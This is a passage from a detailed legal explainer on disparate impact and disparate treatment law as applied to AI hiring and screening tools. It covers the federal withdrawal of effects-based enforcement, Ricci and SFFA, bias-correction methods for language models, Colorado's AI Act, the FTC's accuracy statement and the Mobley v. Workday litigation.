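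Another critic, Morenoff (2026), thinks the office conceded too much, and argues in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that Title VII has never banned neutral practices because of their effects. While the Senate was debating the bill in 1964, an Illinois official ruled that Motorola could not use an aptitude test that fewer Black applicants passed. Senators spent weeks arguing over whether the federal bill would allow the same result. To reassure them, Senator Everett Dirksen negotiated changes that let courts grant relief only against an employer who had "intentionally" engaged in an unlawful practice. Morenoff adds that the 1991 Act left the original prohibitions unchanged.

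This history is a serious argument against the Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs*. It is weaker against disparate-impact liability under the statute as amended in 1991, because section 703(k) describes how a claimant establishes an "unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact". Congress would have had little reason to specify how to prove a claim against a lawful practice.

The statute's text may not settle the question, however. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, even though Congress had amended the section to cover discriminatory results. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, interprets the June opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way. Title VII is harder to reinterpret because section 703(k)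 specifies who must prove what. But *Callais* shows that the Court is willing to read an intent requirement into a law about results, so it could plausibly adopt the office's view even where that view is a poor reading of the text.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

The withdrawal began with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which President Trump issued on 23 April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect depends on who besides federal agencies can bring a claim.

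| Field | What federal agencies have done | Who can still bring a claim over effects |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC closed its pending disparate impact charges in September 2025 | Private claimants, under Title VII |
| Programmes with federal money | Justice dropped its Title VI rules on effects in December 2025, and five other departments followed | Nobody, where a department has dropped its rules |
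| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its rules on effects | Private claimants, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit | The consumer finance bureau removed the effects test from its lending rules in April 2026 | Private claimants can try, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the credit statute |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended all such claims in August 2026 | States, under their own laws |

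Most of these changes appear in a survey by de Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who strongly oppose the administration's policy. They add that the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a second opinion on 12 June that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. Winston & Strawn's *From Oversight to Omission* (2025) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025.

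Liability for effects has been lost most completely under Title VI. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted its rule against methods that have the effect of discriminating, and stated that it would pursue only intentional discrimination by organisations it funds. *Sandoval* bars private suits over effects, so nobody can bring these cases in the department's place. Suppose a police force uses a Justice Department grant to buy a language model that sorts complaints from the public, and the model gives low priority to those written in a dialect common among Black residents. Without evidence of intent, the residents would have no claim under Title VI.

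On 7 August 2026, the FTC issued its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agency will no longer bring credit claims based on effects alone, and it has decided that its general power over unfair business practices does not cover discrimination at all. The FTC says it will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending and will examine whether neutral policies are a pretext for it.

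The agency also calls the four-fifths rule suspect, along with a common method of guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses when a company has no data on race. That method does misclassify people, which can distort an audit that compares outcomes in a real applicant pool. This criticism applies less to a paired test, because the auditor chooses the names and measures how the model responds to them, so no one has to guess a real person's race.

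### Where claims survive in the United States

A private claimant under Title VII still files a charge with the EEOC and then gets a letter allowing her to sue. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the agency's enforcement plan of 4 June 2026 formally prioritizes intentional discrimination. She can therefore expect little help from the agency's investigators with a disparate impact claim, and would have to pay for an audit herself or find a lawyer who will.

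The June opinion does not stop a plaintiff from suing over effects alone. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the opinion is advice to the executive branch and that courts owe it no deference. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* takes the view that it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Defendants can still use its arguments. Courts have also continued to uphold claims over effects. In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a lender under both the housing and credit statutes, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

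Some states also recognise disparate impact in employment law. De Kervor and Levine list New York, California, Illinois, Colorado and Minnesota among them, and several states have recently written disparate impact into their statutes in response to the federal retreat. A company that uses one hiring tool nationwide therefore still has to consider the tool's effects.

The strength of the office's argument also varies by trait. The office left age discrimination aside because the Constitution lets governments treat people differently by age much more freely than by race. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims over age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), although two federal appeals courts have since held that job applicants cannot bring them. The argument is weaker for sex than for race because courts review sex classifications less strictly.

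The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case about middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district began considering poverty at applicants' current schools in admissions to four selective programmes. The share of Asian American pupils fell, and their parents sued for intentional discrimination. They lost because Asian American applicants still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm before it can prove that a neutral policy targeted it.

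Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law. It could also affect how auditors choose a baseline. In an earlier example, a name penalty cut group B's selection rate from 22.5% to 20%, the same as group A's. An auditor would see no harm when comparing the results with the applicant pool, but would see clear harm when comparing them with the results of the same tool without the penalty. If the parents win, a claimant who has evidence that someone added the penalty on purpose would not also need to show an unequal impact ratio.

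### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

British and European law call the equivalent of disparate impact indirect discrimination. Britain adopted the idea from *Griggs* in the Sex Discrimination Act 1975. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must show that an employer applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone, and that it puts both her and others who share her protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

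In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a general skills test to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to explain the cause, but the UK Supreme Court held that they only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, not why. A claimant who challenged an employer's language model in Britain could therefore rely on its results without explaining what happens inside it. The employer could still argue that she failed for a reason of her own, such as missing the deadline.

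The European Union's Court of Justice set a demanding standard in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986). A German department store had limited part-time workers' access to its pension scheme, and most of those workers were women. The court held that the store had to show that the restriction met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for that purpose. EU directives now apply a similar test to race, religion, age and other traits. An employer whose only justification was that its screening tool was convenient would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel but probably not a European court.

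British employers face the same temptation to balance their numbers that worries the office. British law treats racial quotas as direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify, but still holds employers liable for unjustified effects. Intent mainly affects the remedy. If indirect discrimination was unintentional, a tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. The American damages rule of 1991 makes a similar distinction, so both systems can treat unintended effects more leniently without excusing them.

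### If a disparity is only evidence of intent

Under the office's reading, an auditor's figures would matter only as evidence of someone's purpose, and for a language model they are often very weak evidence. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers for developers, finding a gap raised the probability of a deliberate preference from 5% to 14%.

The office would look for stronger evidence in an employer's refusal of a better alternative, and the same method can test that idea. Suppose 330 employers have screening tools with a gap, and 45 of them want the gap. An auditor offers each employer a revised prompt that reduces it, and 40 of the 45 refuse. If the revision is free and clearly works as well, perhaps only 20 of the other 285 refuse, out of inertia or distrust. The probability that an employer who refuses wants the gap is then 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%. If the revision is costly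 or unproven, 171 of the 285 might refuse, and the probability falls to 19%.

The office is therefore right that an employer's refusal to adopt an alternative reveals more when the alternative has no drawbacks. An auditor who expected courts to adopt the office's reading would look for inexpensive changes to the tool, measure whether the revised tool still picks good workers, send the results to the employer and record its response.

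A pointless practice is weaker evidence of a bad motive in a language model than in a human manager. A manager who insists on an irrelevant requirement may well have a hidden reason, but language models pick up irrelevant patterns by accident. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, for example, the candidate listed first had a small advantage. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, and surnames from one ethnic group tend to come late in the alphabet, that group would be at a disadvantage that nobody intended and that has nothing to do with the job.

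Under section 703(k) as written, the employer could be liable to the applicants it had already rejected, because it could not show that the order of the list was necessary. Under the office's reading, the applicants would also have to show that the employer refused an equally good alternative, so an employer that began shuffling the list as soon as an auditor reported the problem would not be liable to them.

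Causation would be easier to prove in that case than it usually is with human decision-makers, because the auditor could shuffle the list, rerun the tool and see whether the disparity disappeared. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Yunsieg Kim and Eisler, 2026) notes more generally that human gatekeepers' reasons are opaque, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and auditors can measure its biases under controlled conditions. Such testing helps with the office's second limit if the claimant can get access to the tool, but it does not reveal what the employer wanted.

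The National Law Review suggests that employers audit their practices under legal privilege, which lets them keep communications with their lawyers confidential. Such an audit can lead an employer to fix its tool, but a rejected applicant may never learn what the audit found.

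## Does correcting a disparity become disparate treatment?

Correcting a disparity becomes disparate treatment when an employer changes the outcome for particular people because of their race or sex. Redesigning a tool before anyone uses it is usually lawful under Title VII, even if the designers study how the design affects each group. The hard cases are training methods that use data about groups to build a model that doesn't take an applicant's race as an input.

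### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write them. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode with them on duty, and based the questions on training manuals and the department's procedures.

On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with six of 19 Black candidates (32%) and three of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three names on the list, so only the ten highest scorers could compete for the eight open posts, and all ten were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city discarded the results. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

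The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It reasoned that the city had rejected the test results because the higher scorers were white, and that this was a decision based on race even though the city was trying to avoid a disparate impact claim. The Court then had to decide whether trying to avoid such a claim could justify the decision.

The firefighters argued that an employer could never discard test results because of race to avoid disparate-impact liability, even if it knew the test was unlawful. The Court rejected this because Congress had banned both kinds of discrimination. It also rejected the city's argument that an honest fear of liability was enough, because employers would then discard lawful tests at the slightest hint of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system. Its intermediate standard requires the employer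 to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have required only good cause to doubt that the test was necessary.

A statistical disparity alone, however large, does not meet the majority's standard because it completes only the first step of a claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that its exams were not job-related or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative. One proposal, reweighting the written and oral parts, would have let the city consider Black candidates for the open posts, but nobody showed that the new weights would identify good officers equally well.

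An employer that discarded its résumé screener's results only because the impact ratio was 0.75 would repeat New Haven's mistake. Many employers could find better evidence, though. New Haven's exams were based on a careful study of the job, while an employer that uses a general language model without a validation study has little evidence that the scores predict good work, and that gap is itself evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. If a paired test shows that the tool penalised certain names, the employer can discard the results because the tool treated applicants unequally, rather than because too many people from one group passed.

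The timing of a correction also matters. The Supreme Court wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before it uses a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By the time New Haven acted, candidates had studied for months. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 to buy the materials and pay a neighbour to record them. Applicants seldom study for a particular version of a résumé screener, so they rely on it less. But an employer that reruns this year's applications through a second model because it dislikes the racial results of the first still takes places from identifiable people, unlike one that changes the model for next year's applicants.

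### What the Harvard case added

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), usually called *SFFA*, the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered applicants' race. *Inside the Decision* (Hamid and Shah, 2023), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that all six conservative justices found that both programmes violated equal protection. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the flaws the majority identified included vague goals, crude racial categories and the use of race as a "negative" against Asian American applicants.

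*SFFA* concerned universities that are public or take federal money, and it did not interpret Title VII. It therefore left in place *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Court let a private employer reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who had long been shut out of the skilled jobs that the programme led to. An employer that relied on *Weber* today would still be taking a considerable risk, because counting race in favour of some applicants for a limited number of jobs counts it against the others, just as it does in university admissions.

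A university would plainly lose under *SFFA* if its admissions model added points for an applicant's race. The decision gives much less guidance on whether a developer may use racial data while building a model that will not take race as an input.

### Two readings of race-aware design

Some scholars think such a developer already needs a legal justification. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, predicted that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", because judges increasingly reject numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, defended race-aware models, but started from the view that any such model is a prima facie violation.

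Ho and Xiang looked to affirmative action law for a legal justification for such corrections. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, they preferred to rely on a line of government contracting cases that had long allowed some explicit racial preferences. Since *SFFA*, developers can rely on such exceptions with much less confidence.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues against these scholars that a court should first ask whether the designer discriminated against anyone, and consider a justification only if the answer is yes. Employers already collect racial data and advertise more widely to diversify their applicants, and courts do not treat this as discrimination.

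Kim's main argument is that no single correct model exists to serve as a baseline before designers consider fairness, because many models can do the same job about equally well while selecting different people. A white applicant whom the final model rejects therefore cannot say that the correction took away a place she already had.

*Ricci* supports Kim on this point. When New Haven's consultants studied the job, they deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. The Supreme Court described this without criticism and relied heavily on the consultants' careful preparation in finding the exams job-related. If any use of racial data in design were disparate treatment, the exams that the Court protected would have been suspect.

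But *Ricci* interpreted only Title VII and did not decide the constitutional question, so a police force or a state university has less protection than a private employer. Kim's argument is also weaker once a finished model exists. If a vendor adjusts a working screener solely to change its racial results, a claimant's expert can run both versions and list the people who passed only under the original.

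### Removing names and adding instructions

Deleting the name from every résumé treats all applicants alike, so this correction carries the least legal risk. It is often not very effective, because other details can reveal an applicant's sex or race. Amazon's recruiting model marked down graduates of women's colleges, and the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured persisted when alumni groups, rather than names, indicated applicants' race.

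Hiding a trait from a model can even widen the gap between groups. Kim cites Gillis and Spiess, who found that excluding characteristics such as race from mortgage data increased price differences between groups. This can happen when the same fact means different things in different groups. Suppose a career break predicts little about women's future work, because they often took it to raise children, but predicts more about men's. A model that cannot tell women from men has to apply the same penalty to both, which lowers more women's scores because more women have breaks.

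With many recent language models, deleting applicants' names would remove an advantage for Black and female applicants. The employer's impact ratio could then get worse even though the tool had stopped treating people differently because of their names. An employer that judged the change only by that ratio might restore the names, and would then be choosing to keep a racial preference.

An instruction to ignore race and sex also applies equally to everyone, but large gaps can remain, as Karvonen and Marks found. An employer might then strengthen the wording until the gap disappears, moving from a neutral rule such as "Do not consider race" to "make sure under-represented candidates get their share of interviews," which requires the model to sort people by group. Under *Johnson Controls*, the second prompt is disparate treatment even if the employer's motive is good.

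### Rebalancing the data

If a model's training data includes few good engineers who are women, a developer can add more examples of them. The developer uses sex to choose the examples, but the finished model can still apply the same standard to every applicant. Kim counts addressing gaps in the data among the strategies that do not amount to disparate treatment, and the oversampling in New Haven is a close parallel.

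*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the technology law firm ZwillGen, gives a technical reason for correcting disparities. Early facial-recognition systems were trained mostly on the faces of white men and made more mistakes with everyone else's. Better training sets made the systems accurate for more people without making them worse at recognising white men.

Rewriting the data is riskier than adding to it. A developer might take past hiring records and change some rejected women to "hired" until men and women have the same hiring rate. If an investigation had shown that those women were wrongly rejected, the developer would be correcting an error. If the developer picked them only because they were women, the model would learn to give women an advantage that nobody had shown to reflect their ability, and the men it later rejected would have a much stronger claim of disparate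 treatment.

### Corrections that hide the treatment

Many researchers hoped to avoid the conflict by giving a model each person's group during training, along with a penalty for unequal outcomes, and then withholding the group when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) showed in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that when other features reveal a person's group, the model can use those features to treat the groups differently anyway.

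In one example, an employer hires people based on work experience, and women have less of it on average. The data also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but correlates with sex. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women learns to favour applicants with long hair.

Suppose applicants originally got one point per year of experience and needed 10 to pass. The corrected model adds 3 points for long hair and raises the pass mark to 12 to keep the number of hires the same. A long-haired man with 9 years of experience used to fail and now passes. A short-haired woman with 11 years used to pass and now fails, although the correction was meant to help women.

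Lipton and colleagues also showed that separate pass marks for each group generally achieve the same reduction in disparity with less loss of accuracy. They concluded that open treatment by group is better than hidden treatment. This is persuasive as engineering advice, but an employer who followed it would be using the method that Title VII most clearly forbids.

A paired test that changes only the name would not detect the bonus for long hair. An auditor would have to compare which features gained or lost weight after the correction. If the penalty made the model ignore something irrelevant to the job, such as a harmless career break, the correction removed a barrier for everyone with that feature. If the penalty made the model reward something irrelevant because women tend to have it, the feature is a proxy for sex. A developer who knew this and kept the feature for that reason would be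 close to disparate treatment by proxy.

Picking the least unequal of several randomly varied models, as Laufer and colleagues did, is less likely to produce such a bonus, because nobody trained any of the models to favour a group. A critic could still say that an employer who did this chose its model because of race. The best answer is the passage in *Ricci* on designing a test before using it, so an employer should choose the model before it has real applicants to rank.

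### Separate pass marks

An employer that sets separate pass marks for different groups changes people's results because of their group. Section 703(l), another part of the 1991 Act, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs because of a protected trait. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, compares race-dependent adjustments inside an algorithm to a points system and warns that courts may find them unlawful.

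The résumé screener selected 100 people from group A and 75 from group B for 175 interview places. Suppose the employer equalises the numbers by raising group A's pass mark and lowering group B's until 87 people from A and 88 from B are selected. The 13 people from group A who lose their places would have a disparate treatment claim, because each of them would have passed with the same score as a member of group B.

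If the employer instead deletes an instruction to mark down career breaks, some people from group A will also lose their places to people with breaks, but they would lose them even if they belonged to group B. A vendor might argue that a model's reading of a résumé is not a "test" under section 703(l), but the general ban on disparate treatment would still prohibit the separate pass marks.

### Erasing the trait inside the model

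Karvonen and Marks needed group labels to find models' internal representations of race and sex, but their edit then moved every applicant to the same midpoint between the groups. A strict reader could object that this moves Black and white applicants in opposite directions.

The objection is weak because the correction moves everyone to the same point. A clerk who covers the names on application forms also has to find each name first, and nobody would call that racial discrimination. Moving group B past the midpoint to offset a disparity with some other cause would be different, because it would work like a bonus for belonging to group B.

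Erasing a model's representation of ethnicity can have side effects, because that representation may overlap with facts an employer has good reason to value, such as fluency in a second language. A developer should check that the edited model still recognises those facts. The result may not last either, because a new prompt or a little extra training can create a gap, as happened in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann.

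Corrections can overshoot too, as Google's did with Gemini's pictures of historical figures. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap reversed from older to newer models, which would also fit an overcorrection, although they did not test the cause. A paired test after each correction should therefore look for a new gap in the opposite direction. It should also cover traits the developer did not intend to change, since *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that alignment training lowered the hiring odds associated with disability.

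### Colorado's law of 2024

The dispute over whether a duty to prevent disparities forces companies to discriminate reached a federal court in Colorado in April 2026. The state had passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute in May 2024. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the statute required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Algorithmic discrimination included both unequal treatment and unequal impact. Developers had to disclose how they trained their systems and what risks of discrimination might arise, and deployers had to assess each system's impact.

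The governor and the attorney general both had reservations, and legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compelled speech, burdened business in other states, was too vague and violated equal protection.

On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case and made two equal protection arguments. It argued that liability for unequal effects compels companies to discriminate in order to equalise their results. It also argued that the law authorised discrimination by exempting systems whose only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

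The strength of the first argument depends on the methods available. If a developer could meet the duty only by setting separate pass marks, Colorado would have been pushing it into disparate treatment. But the law required reasonable care, not equal results, and a developer could start by deleting names, filling gaps in the data or erasing the model's representation of race. The department also used the first argument against Title VII in its June opinion.

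The second argument has less support in *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court said it did not question efforts to give all groups a fair opportunity to apply. The argument would be stronger against a system that widened the pool by hiding job advertisements from white people.

The law changed before the court reached these questions. xAI and the attorney general jointly proposed a pause, and the judge ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May the governor signed a bill repealing and replacing the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care and mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, starting on 1 January 2027. The firm noted that xAI could still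 challenge the new law.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a different objection to correcting disparities, namely that it can deceive customers. An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Steptoe, a law firm, sets out the reasoning:

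1. AI companies market their systems as giving the best answers that current technology allows.
2. Customers therefore expect accuracy, and seldom check what they get.
3. A company that deliberately steers its model towards another goal without saying so is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive.
4. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and a state law that requires such steering conflicts with federal law.

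Ordinary mistakes do not count, and a company can avoid the problem with a clear and prominent disclosure. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example in the announcement, although the state had already repealed it.

Several critics reply that accuracy has no neutral baseline. ZwillGen argues that a model has no natural state for developers to distort, because it doesn't answer factual questions reliably until developers train it. Many questions also have no single best answer. When the firm asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, all of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

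The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, adds that an uncorrected model is often the inaccurate one. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. It also argues that customers may reasonably expect a hiring tool to comply with discrimination law.

The critics' argument about baselines is stronger for a chatbot than for a hiring tool, because an employer can compare a hiring tool's predictions with how people later perform. If a vendor advertised a screener as finding the best candidates and secretly added points for one group, the FTC's theory would fit well, and the deceived customer would be the employer. But comparing predictions with performance works only if performance is measured correctly. In the earlier example of biased supervisors, a vendor who switched from the model that matched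 every rating to the one that judged every worker correctly would seem to suppress accuracy while improving it.

Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs. Moriarty also considers the attack on state laws weak, because a company can satisfy both the FTC and a law like Colorado's by disclosing what it has done. For instance, a vendor could tell employers that it erases signals of race and sex, and publish how this changed the tool's predictions.

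The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and no final version has been found since. A final version would show which cases the agency might bring, but BCLP (2026), another law firm, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

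## Who is liable: the developer, the vendor or the organisation that uses the model?

Under American law, the employer that uses a model is the easiest party to sue, because discrimination statutes regulate whoever makes decisions about applicants. A federal court in California has also allowed a case to proceed against a vendor whose software screens applicants for other companies. The developer of a general-purpose model usually falls outside these statutes, even when its model contributes to a disparity.

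### Whom the statutes reach

Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all apply to employers and to employment agencies, which are businesses that regularly find workers for employers. All three also define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

An employer that buys a biased tool is still responsible for using it. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the Supreme Court noted that an employer cannot avoid Title VII by handing a discriminatory programme to another company. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who advises employers to check their vendors' tools even when the vendors advertise them as unbiased.

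Title VII covers how a developer such as OpenAI hires its own staff. But when nurses apply to a hospital that uses its model, the developer is neither hiring them nor finding them for the hospital. To hold the developer liable under Title VII, a nurse would have to argue that it was acting as the hospital's agent. The leading case on software companies as agents concerns a vendor.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

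Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a platform companies use to collect and screen applications, and that he was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies that rejected him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). One problem, according to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), was that the complaint did not make clear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory".

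Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and the EEOC, which had not yet abandoned disparate impact cases, submitted a brief supporting him. Lin ruled on the new complaint in July 2024 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

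Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the job advertisements himself and screening people who have already applied is different from finding candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to its software the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The evidence included Workday's own marketing, which said its product could do this automatically, and a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

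Workday replied that only the employer is liable for what its agent does. Lin tested this with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool for screening out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers what it does. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also cited a case in which a court held a benefits administrator liable as an agent for using tables that gave women lower pensions. In her view, the administrator should not escape liability by selling the employer software that does the same calculation.

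Her ruling does not cover all software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is also not an agent merely because an employer sends rejections through it.

The disparate impact claims also survived, although Mobley had no selection rates for any group. Lin compared his record to that of 100 qualified applicants who all failed at one employer. How surprising that record is depends on how often fair screening would pass someone like him. If he had a 5% chance each time and the results were independent, he would fail 100 times in a row about 0.6% of the time, but with a 2% chance this would happen about 13% of the time. The record was enough for the claims to proceed, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison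 of selection rates between groups.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim. She accepted that the software could have inferred Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his 1995 graduation. But she found that he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and that awareness of their effects was not enough. He may ask to restore the claim if discovery produces evidence of intent.

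### The collective of older applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday had said that companies rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

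Workday also argued that it does not recommend anyone. One of its tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" result could count as denying a recommendation, even if someone at the hiring company made the final decision. This reasoning would also cover many language models that only score or rank candidates.

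In the order, the court tries to separate the vendor's contribution from the employer's. It excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday would then be like the spreadsheet. It leaves for later whether any disparity came from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. That may be hard to determine because Mobley alleges that one tool learns from each employer's past choices, which would mean that the vendor built a system that repeats the employer's bias.

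Two months later Lin included applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that issue for later too.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age statute does not let job applicants sue over unequal effects, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. Bussing reports in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin also dismissed the claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim, but allowed both to be amended. That applicant had cancer and asthma, and the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition.

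The amended complaint alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June Lin let this claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed the California claims, because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under California law, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the applicants do not first have to prove that Workday's customers broke the law. The ruling could matter to people outside California, since many AI companies have their headquarters there.

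Workday denies the allegations. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling on age claims. She reasoned that an appeal at that point would not bring the case closer to an end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). In November Workday asked her to break up the collective, which had grown to about 15,000 people (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

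After almost four years, the court has settled several legal questions for this case, but it has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

| Question | Ruling so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as an agent? | Yes, if employers delegate part of hiring to it | Whether Workday's customers did so |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Not on the facts alleged | Only an appeal could reopen this |
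| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Mobley did not allege enough | He can try again with new evidence |
| Can applicants sue over effects on older people? | Yes | An appeals court could disagree |
| Did the tools cause a disparity? | The allegations are plausible | The statistics, the cause and any defence |
| Can the older applicants sue together? | Yes, provisionally | The hearing in March 2027 |

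These are also the rulings of one trial judge, so other courts can take a different view.

### Evidence that the applicants could not get

The applicants now have to prove a disparity, and a ruling of 29 May 2026 made that harder. They had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could therefore say publicly that it tests for bias while keeping the results confidential.

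The applicants had also asked for data on the people who applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused this too, because Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under the standard contract, which CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes, the customer owns its content. When the applicants demanded the data from the customers, some told them to ask Workday.

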